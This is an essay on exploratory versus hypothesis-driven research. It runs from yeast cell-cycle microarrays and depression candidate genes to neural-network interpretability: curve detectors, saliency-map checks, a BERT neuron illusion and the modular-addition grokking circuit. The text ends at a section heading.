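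Spellman and colleagues multiplied each score by a measure of how closely the gene resembled genes already known to follow the cycle. They then combined data from the two cultures they had stopped and from an earlier survey, *A genome-wide transcriptional analysis of the mitotic cell cycle* (Cho and colleagues, 1998), which had found 416 periodic genes. They left the centrifuge culture out of the score because they couldn't line up its timing with the others.

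The scores had no gap between genes that cycle and genes that don't. Spellman and colleagues set the cut-off so that 95 of the 104 genes already known to cycle from older methods passed. In total, 800 genes passed, more than a tenth of the genome. They called the cut-off "in the end arbitrary", but they estimated how many genes would pass by chance. When they shuffled the data across both genes and times and rescored them, 24 "genes" passed. When they shuffled only the times within each gene, 75 passed. By those counts, about 3% to 9% of the 800 are false positives.

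Some of the 800 were genes that nobody would have thought to test individually. For example, the activity of many genes for making methionine, a building block of proteins, rose and fell with the cell cycle. The team called this unexpected and offered three possible explanations, all of which they thought of after seeing the result.

### Franklin's case for wide instruments

Franklin uses these two experiments to separate two kinds of theory. Background theory is general knowledge of how such systems work, for instance that cells control proteins partly through mRNA. A local theory concerns the particular objects under study, such as the belief that histones follow the cycle. Hereford's group had both. Spellman's group had plenty of background theory, which told them to measure mRNA and to line up the cells, but no local theory to direct them to one gene over another. Franklin counts their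 work as exploratory for that reason, and compares it to mapping. (Steinle's explorers were worse off, since they lacked even settled concepts.)

The argument for working this way is efficiency. With a narrow instrument, which gives one or a few measurements per trial, an undirected search mostly fails. If 800 of 6,200 yeast genes follow the cell cycle, 100 blots of randomly chosen genes would find about 13 of them. A researcher whose local theory is right half the time would find 50 from the same number of blots. Franklin suggests that this advantage, more than any logic of falsification, may be why scientists so often start from hypotheses. A wide instrument measures all the genes in each trial, so the advantage largely disappears, and the researcher also finds connections that would have seemed too unlikely to justify a day of blotting.

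Exploratory surveys still depend on background theory. Franklin retells a remark attributed to the physicist George Darwin, that one should occasionally try a crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. A microarray study is more promising because biologists have good reason to think that mRNA is involved in what they want to explain. A sparse autoencoder is also a wide instrument in Franklin's sense, but its background theory is much less secure.

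Franklin sets aside the question of truth to discuss efficiency, and so leaves out a drawback of wide instruments. Testing 6,200 genes at the usual 0.05 threshold would give about 310 false positives if none of them followed the cycle. The shuffling test made the yeast survey believable, but it is not part of Franklin's argument.

### How much of the yeast list held up

Spellman and colleagues compared their list with Cho's, which had 421 genes by their count, and found 304 genes on both. Spellman's score had used Cho's data, so this overlap is less impressive than it would be between independent lists. Even with Cho's data included, the other 117 genes on Cho's list did not appear to be clearly periodic.

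Cooper and Shedden (2003), in *Microarray analysis of gene expression during the cell cycle*, made two more serious objections. One was that the cut-off was circular. Spellman's group had lowered it until most of the known genes passed, so they could not cite the known genes on the list as confirmation. This is fair, but the number of genes admitted limits the objection's force. If the score had nothing to do with the cell cycle, a cut-off that admitted 91% of the known genes would have admitted about 91% of all genes, or some 5,600, but it admitted only 800. The known genes helped shape the score, which explains some of the difference, though it's hard to believe it explains all of it.

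Their other objection was that stopping a whole culture does not synchronise it. The cells may instead be recovering together from a shock, and the recovery could make gene activity rise and fall. Shuffling can't detect this error because it destroys every pattern in time, so a shared stress response would stand out from the shuffled data just as a real cycle would. Shedden and Cooper's 2002 reanalysis found stronger patterns than in randomised data, but a gene that cycled strongly in one experiment might hardly cycle in another, and the centrifuge culture gave different peak times from the rest. Cooper and Shedden also cite a computer search of the three stopped cultures, which found 367 genes periodic in at least one culture but only 42 periodic in all three.

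Cooper and Shedden admit that most cell biologists reject their view of synchronisation. The original study also contained evidence against it. In cells that were not dividing, Spellman's group had switched on two proteins that drive the cell cycle, and more than half of the 800 genes responded to one or both.

Much of the later disagreement came from how researchers analysed the data. The main evidence is a 2005 benchmark by de Lichtenberg and colleagues. *Spectral estimation in unevenly sampled space of periodically expressed microarray time series* recounts that they found remarkably poor agreement between methods on how many genes were periodic, and proposed three sets of genes for testing the methods. One set held 113 genes identified in small-scale experiments, and another held 352 genes whose control regions bind known cell-cycle proteins. Most of the newer, more elaborate methods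 did worse than the analyses published with the original data, because they considered the pattern of a gene's expression over time but ignored how much the expression changed. The same fault may explain a discrepancy in bacteria. *Transcriptome changes and cAMP oscillations in an archaeal cell cycle* reports that a list of 553 periodic genes shrank to 44 in one reanalysis and 43 in another, both of which ignored the size of the change.

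Three surveys of fission yeast, a distant relative, also disagreed. They listed 407, 747 and 750 genes, and only 171 were on all three lists. *The more the merrier* (2006) traced most of the disagreement to interpretation and found only minor biases from the experiments. According to *Transcriptional Waves in the Yeast Cell Cycle* (2005), well over 2,000 of 5,000 genes in one of the surveys oscillated slightly but measurably, and the researchers simply took the top 750.

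The best later check used RNA sequencing, which measures mRNA directly, without a slide. Kelliher, Leman and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Conservation of the Cell-Cycle-Regulated Transcriptional Program in the Fungal Pathogen*, sampled budding yeast every five minutes for more than two cycles and ranked the genes by four methods. They estimated that 1,246 genes, about a fifth of those active, are periodic. Their top 1,600 genes included between 57% and 89% of each earlier list. Their periodic genes peaked in much the same order in their own data, in Spellman's and in a third set from cells selected by size, which makes a pure shock response unlikely. Kelliher and colleagues did not find a clear boundary between periodic and non-periodic genes either.

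Spellman's group was right that far more genes follow the cycle than Hereford's group had thought, and the order in which the genes peak has held up well. The count of 800 has not held up, and probably no count could, because genes follow the cycle to different degrees and each team had to choose a cutoff.

### Candidate genes for depression

Depression runs in families, so geneticists looked for variants (places where people's DNA differs) that are more common in people who have had it. While reading DNA was expensive, they had to choose where to look. *Blood-based gene expression signatures of medication-free outpatients with major depressive disorder* explains that they chose mainly on biological grounds. They picked genes involved in stress hormones, the growth of new nerve cells, or signalling with monoamines, the group of brain chemicals that includes serotonin. Researchers eventually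 implicated more than 100 of these "candidate genes". Many studies added a condition, for example that a variant causes depression only in people who have been through severe stress.

This research was hypothesis-driven, and researchers had a reason for choosing each target. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested how well the approach had worked. They examined 18 genes, each studied at least ten times for depression, in samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They preregistered the analyses, used several definitions of depression, and tested the variants alone and in combination with people's circumstances.

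Border and colleagues found no clear evidence that any of the 18 candidate genes was associated with depression. As a set, these genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. The researchers concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that most of the reported associations were likely false positives.

Defenders of candidate genes had argued that earlier large studies missed real effects because they measured depression crudely, corrected for tests across the whole genome, and ignored the environment. Border and colleagues tested the candidates directly, so they did not need to make that correction. They also included environmental conditions and showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result. Interactions between a gene and the environment take more data to detect than the effects of a gene alone, so the evidence against interactions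 is somewhat weaker.

There were earlier warning signs in a review of gene-environment studies across psychiatry, which Border and colleagues cite. In that review, 96% of first reports were positive, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The replications that found no effect also had larger samples than those that found one. If the effects were real, larger samples should have been more likely to detect them.

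### What a genome-wide scan does differently

A genome-wide scan tests common variants across all of a person's DNA, with no view about which ones matter. There are several million of these, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so in populations of European descent they amount to about a million independent tests. The Bonferroni correction therefore sets the threshold at

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

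Without the correction, a scan of a million irrelevant variants would report about 50,000 of them.

A result must be about 5.45 standard errors from zero to pass the corrected threshold, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary one, so studies need a great many people. For a trait measured on a scale, a variant that explains a share s of the variation between people will on average lie √(Ns) standard errors from zero in a sample of N people. Suppose s is 0.02%, a plausible size for one common variant. With 200,000 people, the average is 6.3, and the variant passes the corrected threshold about 80% of the time. With 500 people, the average is 0.3, and the variant passes even the ordinary threshold only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an irrelevant variant.

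A small study also exaggerates the size of any effect it finds. With 500 people, a variant can pass the lax threshold only if it appears to explain at least 0.77% of the differences, nearly 40 times its real effect in this example. This is probably why candidate studies so often reported large effects.

The value of a prior hypothesis can be put into the same calculation. Let p be the share of tested variants that really matter, w the chance of detecting one that does, and a the threshold. Then the share of positive results that are true is

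pw / (pw + (1 − p)a).

Suppose biological insight is so good that one candidate in ten is real, while only one variant in 10,000 is real in a scan.

| | Small candidate study | Large genome-wide scan |
|---|---|---|
| Tested variants that matter | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Threshold | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of detecting a real effect | 6% | 80% |
| Positive results that are true | 12% | 99.9% |

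The candidate study starts with a thousandfold advantage, but most of its positive results are still false. A larger sample would reduce that share. Even if the sample were large enough to detect every real effect, though, 31% of positive results would be false at the 0.05 threshold. All of this is for an honest study with one test per gene. Researchers who could choose among variants, definitions of depression and kinds of stress had many more chances of a false positive.

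A prior hypothesis helps in this calculation if it raises p. Border's comparison with other genes suggests that the hypotheses about depression genes had not raised it. Hereford had much better grounds for choosing histones, because biologists had already seen histone levels rise and fall. The effect was also large enough to see in a few blots.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo would blame the tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), she holds that a hypothesis should be accepted when it has passed severe tests, which are tests it would probably have failed if it were false. The origin of the hypothesis doesn't matter. A hypothesis about a gene has not passed a severe test if it was tested on 500 people, even if there were excellent biological reasons for choosing that gene.

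Findings from the scans have replicated better. Howard and colleagues combined three studies with about 800,000 people in 2019 and found 102 variants associated with depression. In a separate sample of 1.3 million people, 87 of the 102 were again significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of this reliability comes from the size of the samples and the significance threshold, but much also comes from testing in a second sample, because a bias specific to one set of participants can produce associations that pass any threshold.

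The results of scans are harder to interpret. *New Evidence for the Role of the Blood-Brain Barrier and Inflammation* argues for searching without hypotheses, but says the few significant genes are not specific to depression. The genes that antidepressants act on have not reached significance in several scans. The paper also argues that some candidate genes involved in the stress response do replicate when researchers take stress into account, so the debate over interactions between genes and stress is not quite settled.

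Researchers still choose genes in advance, and they sometimes run into the old difficulties. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* (2026) looked for immune-system genes whose link with depression depends on childhood maltreatment. In 749 people, 99 of them with depression, the researchers got 717 positive results across five kinds of abuse and neglect. In a second sample of 509 people, almost none remained significant after correction, so the researchers used the uncorrected 0.05 threshold instead. At that threshold 75 of the 717 passed, compared with about 36 expected by chance. The excess may be real, but many of the results are related to one another, which makes a count far from 36 more likely, and the researchers relaxed the threshold after seeing that almost none passed the stricter one.

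### The gorilla in the data

Besides leading to false findings, a hypothesis can stop a researcher from noticing something else. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher tested this in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020). They gave students an invented data set listing the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla.

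Yanai and Lercher gave one group of students three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and also asked whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data. Five of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without (64%). The odds of finding it were almost five times as high without a hypothesis (p = 0.034).

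This evidence is weak. If one fewer student in the second group had found the gorilla, the p-value would have been about 0.08. The groups also differed in more than whether they had a hypothesis. The first had three calculations to do, none of which required a plot, and may have run out of time or interest before drawing one. If so, the lesson is that people should plot their data before they test anything, which takes a few minutes and can be done with any number of hypotheses.

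Teppo Felin and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021). They argued that people always need some prior question or expectation to find one feature of the data more worth noticing than another, which would mean that no group was hypothesis-free.

Franklin's distinction settles much of this dispute. The second group had no local hypothesis about steps and body mass, but they had background knowledge, including what a gorilla looks like and that a scatter plot of health data shouldn't contain one. Felin and colleagues are right that observers need such knowledge, but that doesn't mean they need a specific claim to test. Spellman's group found the methionine genes without one.

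The design has another weakness, which matters more for research on neural networks. Yanai and Lercher had put the gorilla in the data, and it was unmistakable on screen, so every student who reported it was right. Real patterns are often faint, and people who look for them without a hypothesis also find patterns that aren't there. A fairer experiment would give half of each group data with no hidden picture and count how many students still reported a discovery.

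## Curve detectors: when a visible pattern counts as evidence

The students who plotted the step data and saw a gorilla did not need a statistical test to be sure it was there. Some interpretability researchers think much of their best evidence is also clear without one, and their standard example is a group of neurons that respond to curves in photographs.

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Its developers did not train it to look for curves. In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed that several of its neurons seemed to respond to the same curved shape, each at a different angle. Researchers disagreed at the time over whether single neurons represented recognisable things. Some assumed they did, while others suspected that networks mostly used texture and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI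 chose curves as a test case because nearly everyone accepted that networks contain detectors for straight edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, split the claim that these neurons detect curves into four parts. The first is that curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that often appears alongside curves. The second is that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that they have no other significant function, and the fourth is that together they respond to curves in every orientation.

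### The evidence for curve detectors

The team first synthesized images by repeatedly adjusting pixels to raise one neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when the team also optimized for varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so this is causal evidence. But it covers only the neuron's strongest responses, and the neuron could still respond weakly to something quite different.

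The researchers then sampled real photographs across one neuron's whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the expected angle, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative values from curves facing another way. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, and someone who had seen only those might have called the neuron a clock detector. The researchers therefore traced which parts of each photograph contributed to the activation, and found that the curves did.

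Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. His labels matched the neuron's behaviour well, but many photographs in which he had seen no curve also activated the neuron. When the team traced what contributed to these activations, they found faint curves in many of the photographs and suggested that the neuron detected curves better than he did. They may be right, but a blind judgement loses some of its value when researchers overrule it by interpreting images they already know activated the neuron.

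The other weakness is that strong activations are very rare. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts for as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 20. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but that is a large share to explain this way.

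The researchers used artificial drawings to vary one property at a time, much as Faraday had varied his wires. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Two straight lines meeting at an angle had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated photographs of curves, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next in the family started. They also reported that tiny changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

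None of these experiments shows how the network computes the response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights to find out. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each later one. Each weight determines how much the later neuron's activation rises or falls when the earlier neuron fires at that position. Between two detectors with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Early detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path, and the pattern rotates from one later detector to the next. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows each neuron's 50 strongest connections to the layers on either side so that readers can check for cherry-picking.

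Finally, in *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand, with no training. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of different sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the original neurons. The algorithm the team had read from the original network's weights is therefore enough to produce approximately the right behaviour.

The evidence that these neurons detect curves is strong because the methods have different weaknesses. In photographs, a neuron that seems to detect curves might be responding to objects that contain them, such as clocks. Drawings can show a curve without the object, but they are unlike the images the network was trained on. Examining the weights avoids both problems because it doesn't require choosing any images. The claim that the neurons have no other function is the least secure, and Olah and colleagues concede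 that the neurons might also respond to some rare second stimulus.

The case is also weak evidence about how many neurons are understandable, since the team chose curves partly because they would be easy to study. The same network has a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

### Olah and Jermyn's argument

Olah later moved to Anthropic, where he and Adam Jermyn used the curve detectors in a general defence of qualitative research. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) argues that interpretability's first job is to find out which hypotheses to consider, since researchers still dispute whether "feature" is even the right concept. Physicists can design an experiment to decide between general relativity and a particular rival because there are few serious candidates. In the paper's view, interpretability is more like physics in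 the 1800s, when a list of explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and no experiment comparing the listed explanations would have added it.

A summary statistic, such as an average or a correlation, can help decide between two known hypotheses, but it discards most of the data and so rarely suggests a new one. Olah and Jermyn cite Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. Their plots show a loose line, a smooth arc, a straight line with one stray point, and a vertical stack with one stray point. Olah and Jermyn also criticize papers that invent a metric for some property and measure it very carefully without showing that it tracks the property.

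They had made this mistake themselves. Developers of sparse autoencoders usually limit how many dictionary items are active at once by adding a penalty proportional to each item's activation. This also shrinks the activations of items that ought to be strongly active. Anthropic's researchers tried a penalty that levels off:

penalty = (A/B) tanh(Bx),

where x is an item's activation, and A and B are constants. With both constants equal to 1, an activation of 0.1 costs about 0.1, the same as before, but an activation of 5 costs only 1 instead of 5. There is then almost nothing to gain by shrinking it.

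The team judged these autoencoders by how few items were active at once and by how well the language model still worked when it ran on the rewritten activations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the new tanh penalty improved the trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the items, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to how often the items were active, which was far too often for some and on more than 10% of inputs in some cases, but they could not fix it. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a tanh penalty again in a differently built autoencoder, so the idea still had some promise.

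The argument's last step answers the worry that people who look for patterns will find them anywhere. Olah and Jermyn argue that some patterns are too complex and detailed to be noise. If these patterns also cannot come from the instrument or any other outside source, they must reflect something real in the object, even when nobody understands what. They call this the "signal of structure" and see it in Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope and in the weights between curve detectors. They add that such patterns are convincing even if someone cherry-picked them. Cells would still exist even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them.

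That last point depends on how complex the pattern is relative to how much searching was done. Suppose a five-by-five grid has seven large weights in random places. There are 480,700 ways to place them, so the chance that they trace one particular curve is 1 in 480,700. Someone who looks through 100,000 such grids, and would be impressed by any of a hundred shapes, should expect to find about 21 matches by chance, so a single match is poor evidence.

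The curve detectors provide much stronger evidence, because the team could measure each neuron's orientation from photographs and drawings. The probability that three neurons would each have, by chance, the one arrangement of weights that fits their own orientation is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Neighbouring weights in a trained network tend to be similar, so the true odds are less extreme, but the evidence is still strong.

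### Saliency maps and the outline of a bird

The argument has to rule out noise, which is the easier part, and then every other source of the pattern. Saliency maps are an example of how the second part can fail. A saliency map is an image the same size as the input that is supposed to highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's decision. When a network classifies a photograph of a bird, the map often shows a crisp outline of the bird.

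Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set (theirs got above 95% on it) but can't learn any real relation between images and labels. Both the randomised and the shuffled-label networks are null models, which are comparison systems that lack the mechanism being claimed. If a map describes what the original network learned, it should change a great deal when a null model is used instead.

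Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no trained network, and got strikingly similar pictures.

Some other methods still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. One of these methods multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to that pixel. If the image is a white digit on a black background, with background pixels equal to 0 and digit pixels equal to 1, the product is 0 everywhere in the background, whatever the network does, and usually nonzero on the digit. The digit therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random. Randomising the weights scrambles which pixels count for the decision and which count against it, but a viewer looking at the shape won't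 notice.

The result here also depended on the measure used. When Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps by the size of each pixel's score and ignored its sign, the maps from before and after randomisation still looked alike. When they included the sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

Olah and Jermyn themselves say that the signal of structure can't support saliency maps, because the structure may come from the image. So the maps don't refute their argument, but they do show how much it depends on its second condition. Viewers could not tell by looking which maps came from the network and which from the photograph, and Adebayo's team had to run an experiment to find out. The weights between curve detectors avoid this particular problem, since no photograph is involved. The randomisation test has since become a routine check. *Disentangling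 Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, runs it on its own new method. Researchers have also applied the same idea to language models.

### One neuron and several concepts

With text, a misleading pattern can come from the collection of sentences researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They first used questions from the website Quora. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron appeared to detect song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia were about events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

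To see how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. As a control they did the same for 33 random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, and also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

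| Source of the ten sentences | Both judges saw a pattern | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top examples | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction's top examples | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Blinded judges found patterns far more often in the top examples than in random sentences, so the patterns are real. But random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the network uses that neuron for anything in particular. The patterns also differed between collections, with the team counting an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four.

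Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a theme. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one have little to do with those in another. Similarly, people in the northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German, and many in the northernmost villages of Finland speak Sámi, but "north" doesn't mean either language. The judges also contributed some error. The one who reported the most patterns found nearly three times as many per direction as the one who reported the fewest.

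Blinding would have exposed N-rays, but it did not expose this illusion, because the judges were right about the sentences they saw. The mistake was to generalize from one collection to everything the neuron does. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections, and some meanings appear to hold across collections in their data. They divided each collection into five levels of a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one level to the next. This happened within a single collection for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

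### Reading only the strongest examples

In both the clock photographs and the song questions, the most obvious theme came from the strongest examples. Reading only these can lead to confirmation bias, because a researcher who checks a label against the examples that suggested it will find agreement. The Quora list for neuron 221 contains no song titles that failed to activate the neuron and no moderately activating sentences about something else. The researcher could also stretch the label to fit an exception, for example by changing "song titles" to "titles of popular works" if one of the ten sentences were about a film.

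Cammarata's labelling avoided most of this, since he judged photographs from the whole range of activations without knowing each one's activation. The work was slow, and he reported seeing afterimages of curves. Researchers now give the job to language models. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. It tests each one by writing 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched inputs that should not, then revises the descriptions that fail. These tests can show that a description is wrong, but the agent's first descriptions often come from the top examples, so it may never write an input that would reveal that the feature also responds to something else.

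### The demand for falsifiable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which appeared seven months after *Zoom In*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the problem went well beyond top examples. They thought the field relied too heavily on intuition built from individual examples, and that this had already caused illusory progress. They used saliency maps and single neurons as case studies. They wanted researchers to state claims that an experiment could show to be wrong. For example, the experiment with drawn angles could have refuted the claim that a neuron will fire less for a corner than for an arc at the same angle. The claim that a neuron has something to do with curves is hardly testable, since most photographs contain a curve somewhere.

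Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) renewed and extended the demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think methods that intervene on the network come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than pictures do, but still fall short. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can seem to cause the same behaviour.

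Their example of a claim that the data leave open involves a translation model choosing between the masculine and feminine forms of "doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that drives the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only a neuron representing "doctor" would mean that the model is biased, and analyzing the same data more carefully cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

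Defenders of qualitative work can reply that someone has to think of a claim before anyone can test it. Curve detectors were easy to guess, but Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. The researchers were confused at first, but now think the network uses these neurons to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Nobody had proposed such a detector beforehand, just as nobody in early 1831 had proposed that a wire must cut magnetic curves. A rule that only tests count as results would discourage the work that produces things to test. Defenders can also cite the tanh penalty to show that a falsifiable prediction about a bad metric can come true and teach researchers nothing about what they wanted to know.

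These replies are good, but they are compatible with most of what Leavitt and Morcos asked for. Leavitt and Morcos encourage researchers to start from intuition, and *Zoom In* accepts falsifiability as a standard, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The remaining disagreement is about how much a researcher may claim from the pattern alone.

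The history of cells, which Olah and colleagues cite in their support, suggests that seeing a structure can show that it exists without showing how it formed. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that cells are the basic units of living things, that they are both separate entities and building blocks, and that they form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept versions of the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Schwann and his opponents could look at the same cells, but the cells' appearance did not settle where they came from.

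A striking pattern can likewise show that something needs explaining, if researchers have ruled out the input, the data set and the method as its source, and it can supply the concept for a first hypothesis. It cannot show what a neuron does on unexamined inputs, or whether the network uses the neuron as its label suggests. The weights between the curve detectors are good evidence of learned structure, but the claim that these neurons respond only to curves still rests on one person's labels and a limited set of drawings. The Quora list for neuron 221 showed only that some questions about songs lie close together in BERT. The team discovered this limit by repeating the same simple procedure on a second collection of sentences.

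## Modular addition: an unexpected algorithm and rival explanations

Claims about what a vision network's neurons do rest on samples, because nobody can test the network on every possible photograph. Some interpretability researchers avoid this problem by studying small networks that do arithmetic, which they can test on every possible input. Even so, researchers studying the same kind of network have described different algorithms.

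The standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but still failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. It could not have memorised those answers, so it must have learned some general method.

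### Waves in the weights

The network receives the numbers 0 to 112 as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. For each symbol, it stores an embedding, a list of 128 values that training adjusts. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that the network's activations unexpectedly rose and fell periodically as the input number increased.

Nanda then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. The embeddings could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six had any real strength. The attention heads, neurons and output used only five of these, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the range of inputs.

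Nanda had not expected the network to use trigonometry, and nobody on the team was testing for it. He said on the podcast AXRP that being too goal-directed can be a mistake in basic science. The waves suggested that the network might place each number on a circle and add by rotating, because the coordinates of a point moving round a circle are a cosine and a sine.

### How cosines can add

Choose a whole number k from 1 to p − 1 and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. It can then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

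cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer has fixed weights proportional to cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every candidate answer c. Multiplying by these weights and adding gives each candidate a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is 2π × k(a + b − c)/p, so k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, a + b − c must be a multiple of p. The only candidate c that satisfies this is a + b modulo p.

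Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

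Each wave peaks at c = 1, but the next-highest values fall at different c for different waves, so adding the waves widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one. This matters more for large p. With p = 113 and a single wave, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead.

### Testing the algorithm

The periodic structure showed that the network contained waves, but not that it used them to add, so Nanda and colleagues checked the later steps. If the network followed the formula, its output scores would be a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency. Such a sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the real scores with this sum reduced the network's loss (the error that training minimises) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

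They also removed frequencies from the output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In another test, they removed only the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 from random guessing.

These results are hard to explain if the waves are a by-product. The team developed the account on one main network but found broadly consistent results with other primes, numbers of layers and amounts of training data.

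The account also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. The team measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve well before accuracy on unseen questions did. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and the jump came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda told AXRP that he had concentrated on the finished network and that the story of its training "just fell out".

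Two papers address the separate question of why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how training leads two-layer networks to the finished algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theoretical work assumed from the start that waves were the right terms to use, and tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

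### The clock and the pizza

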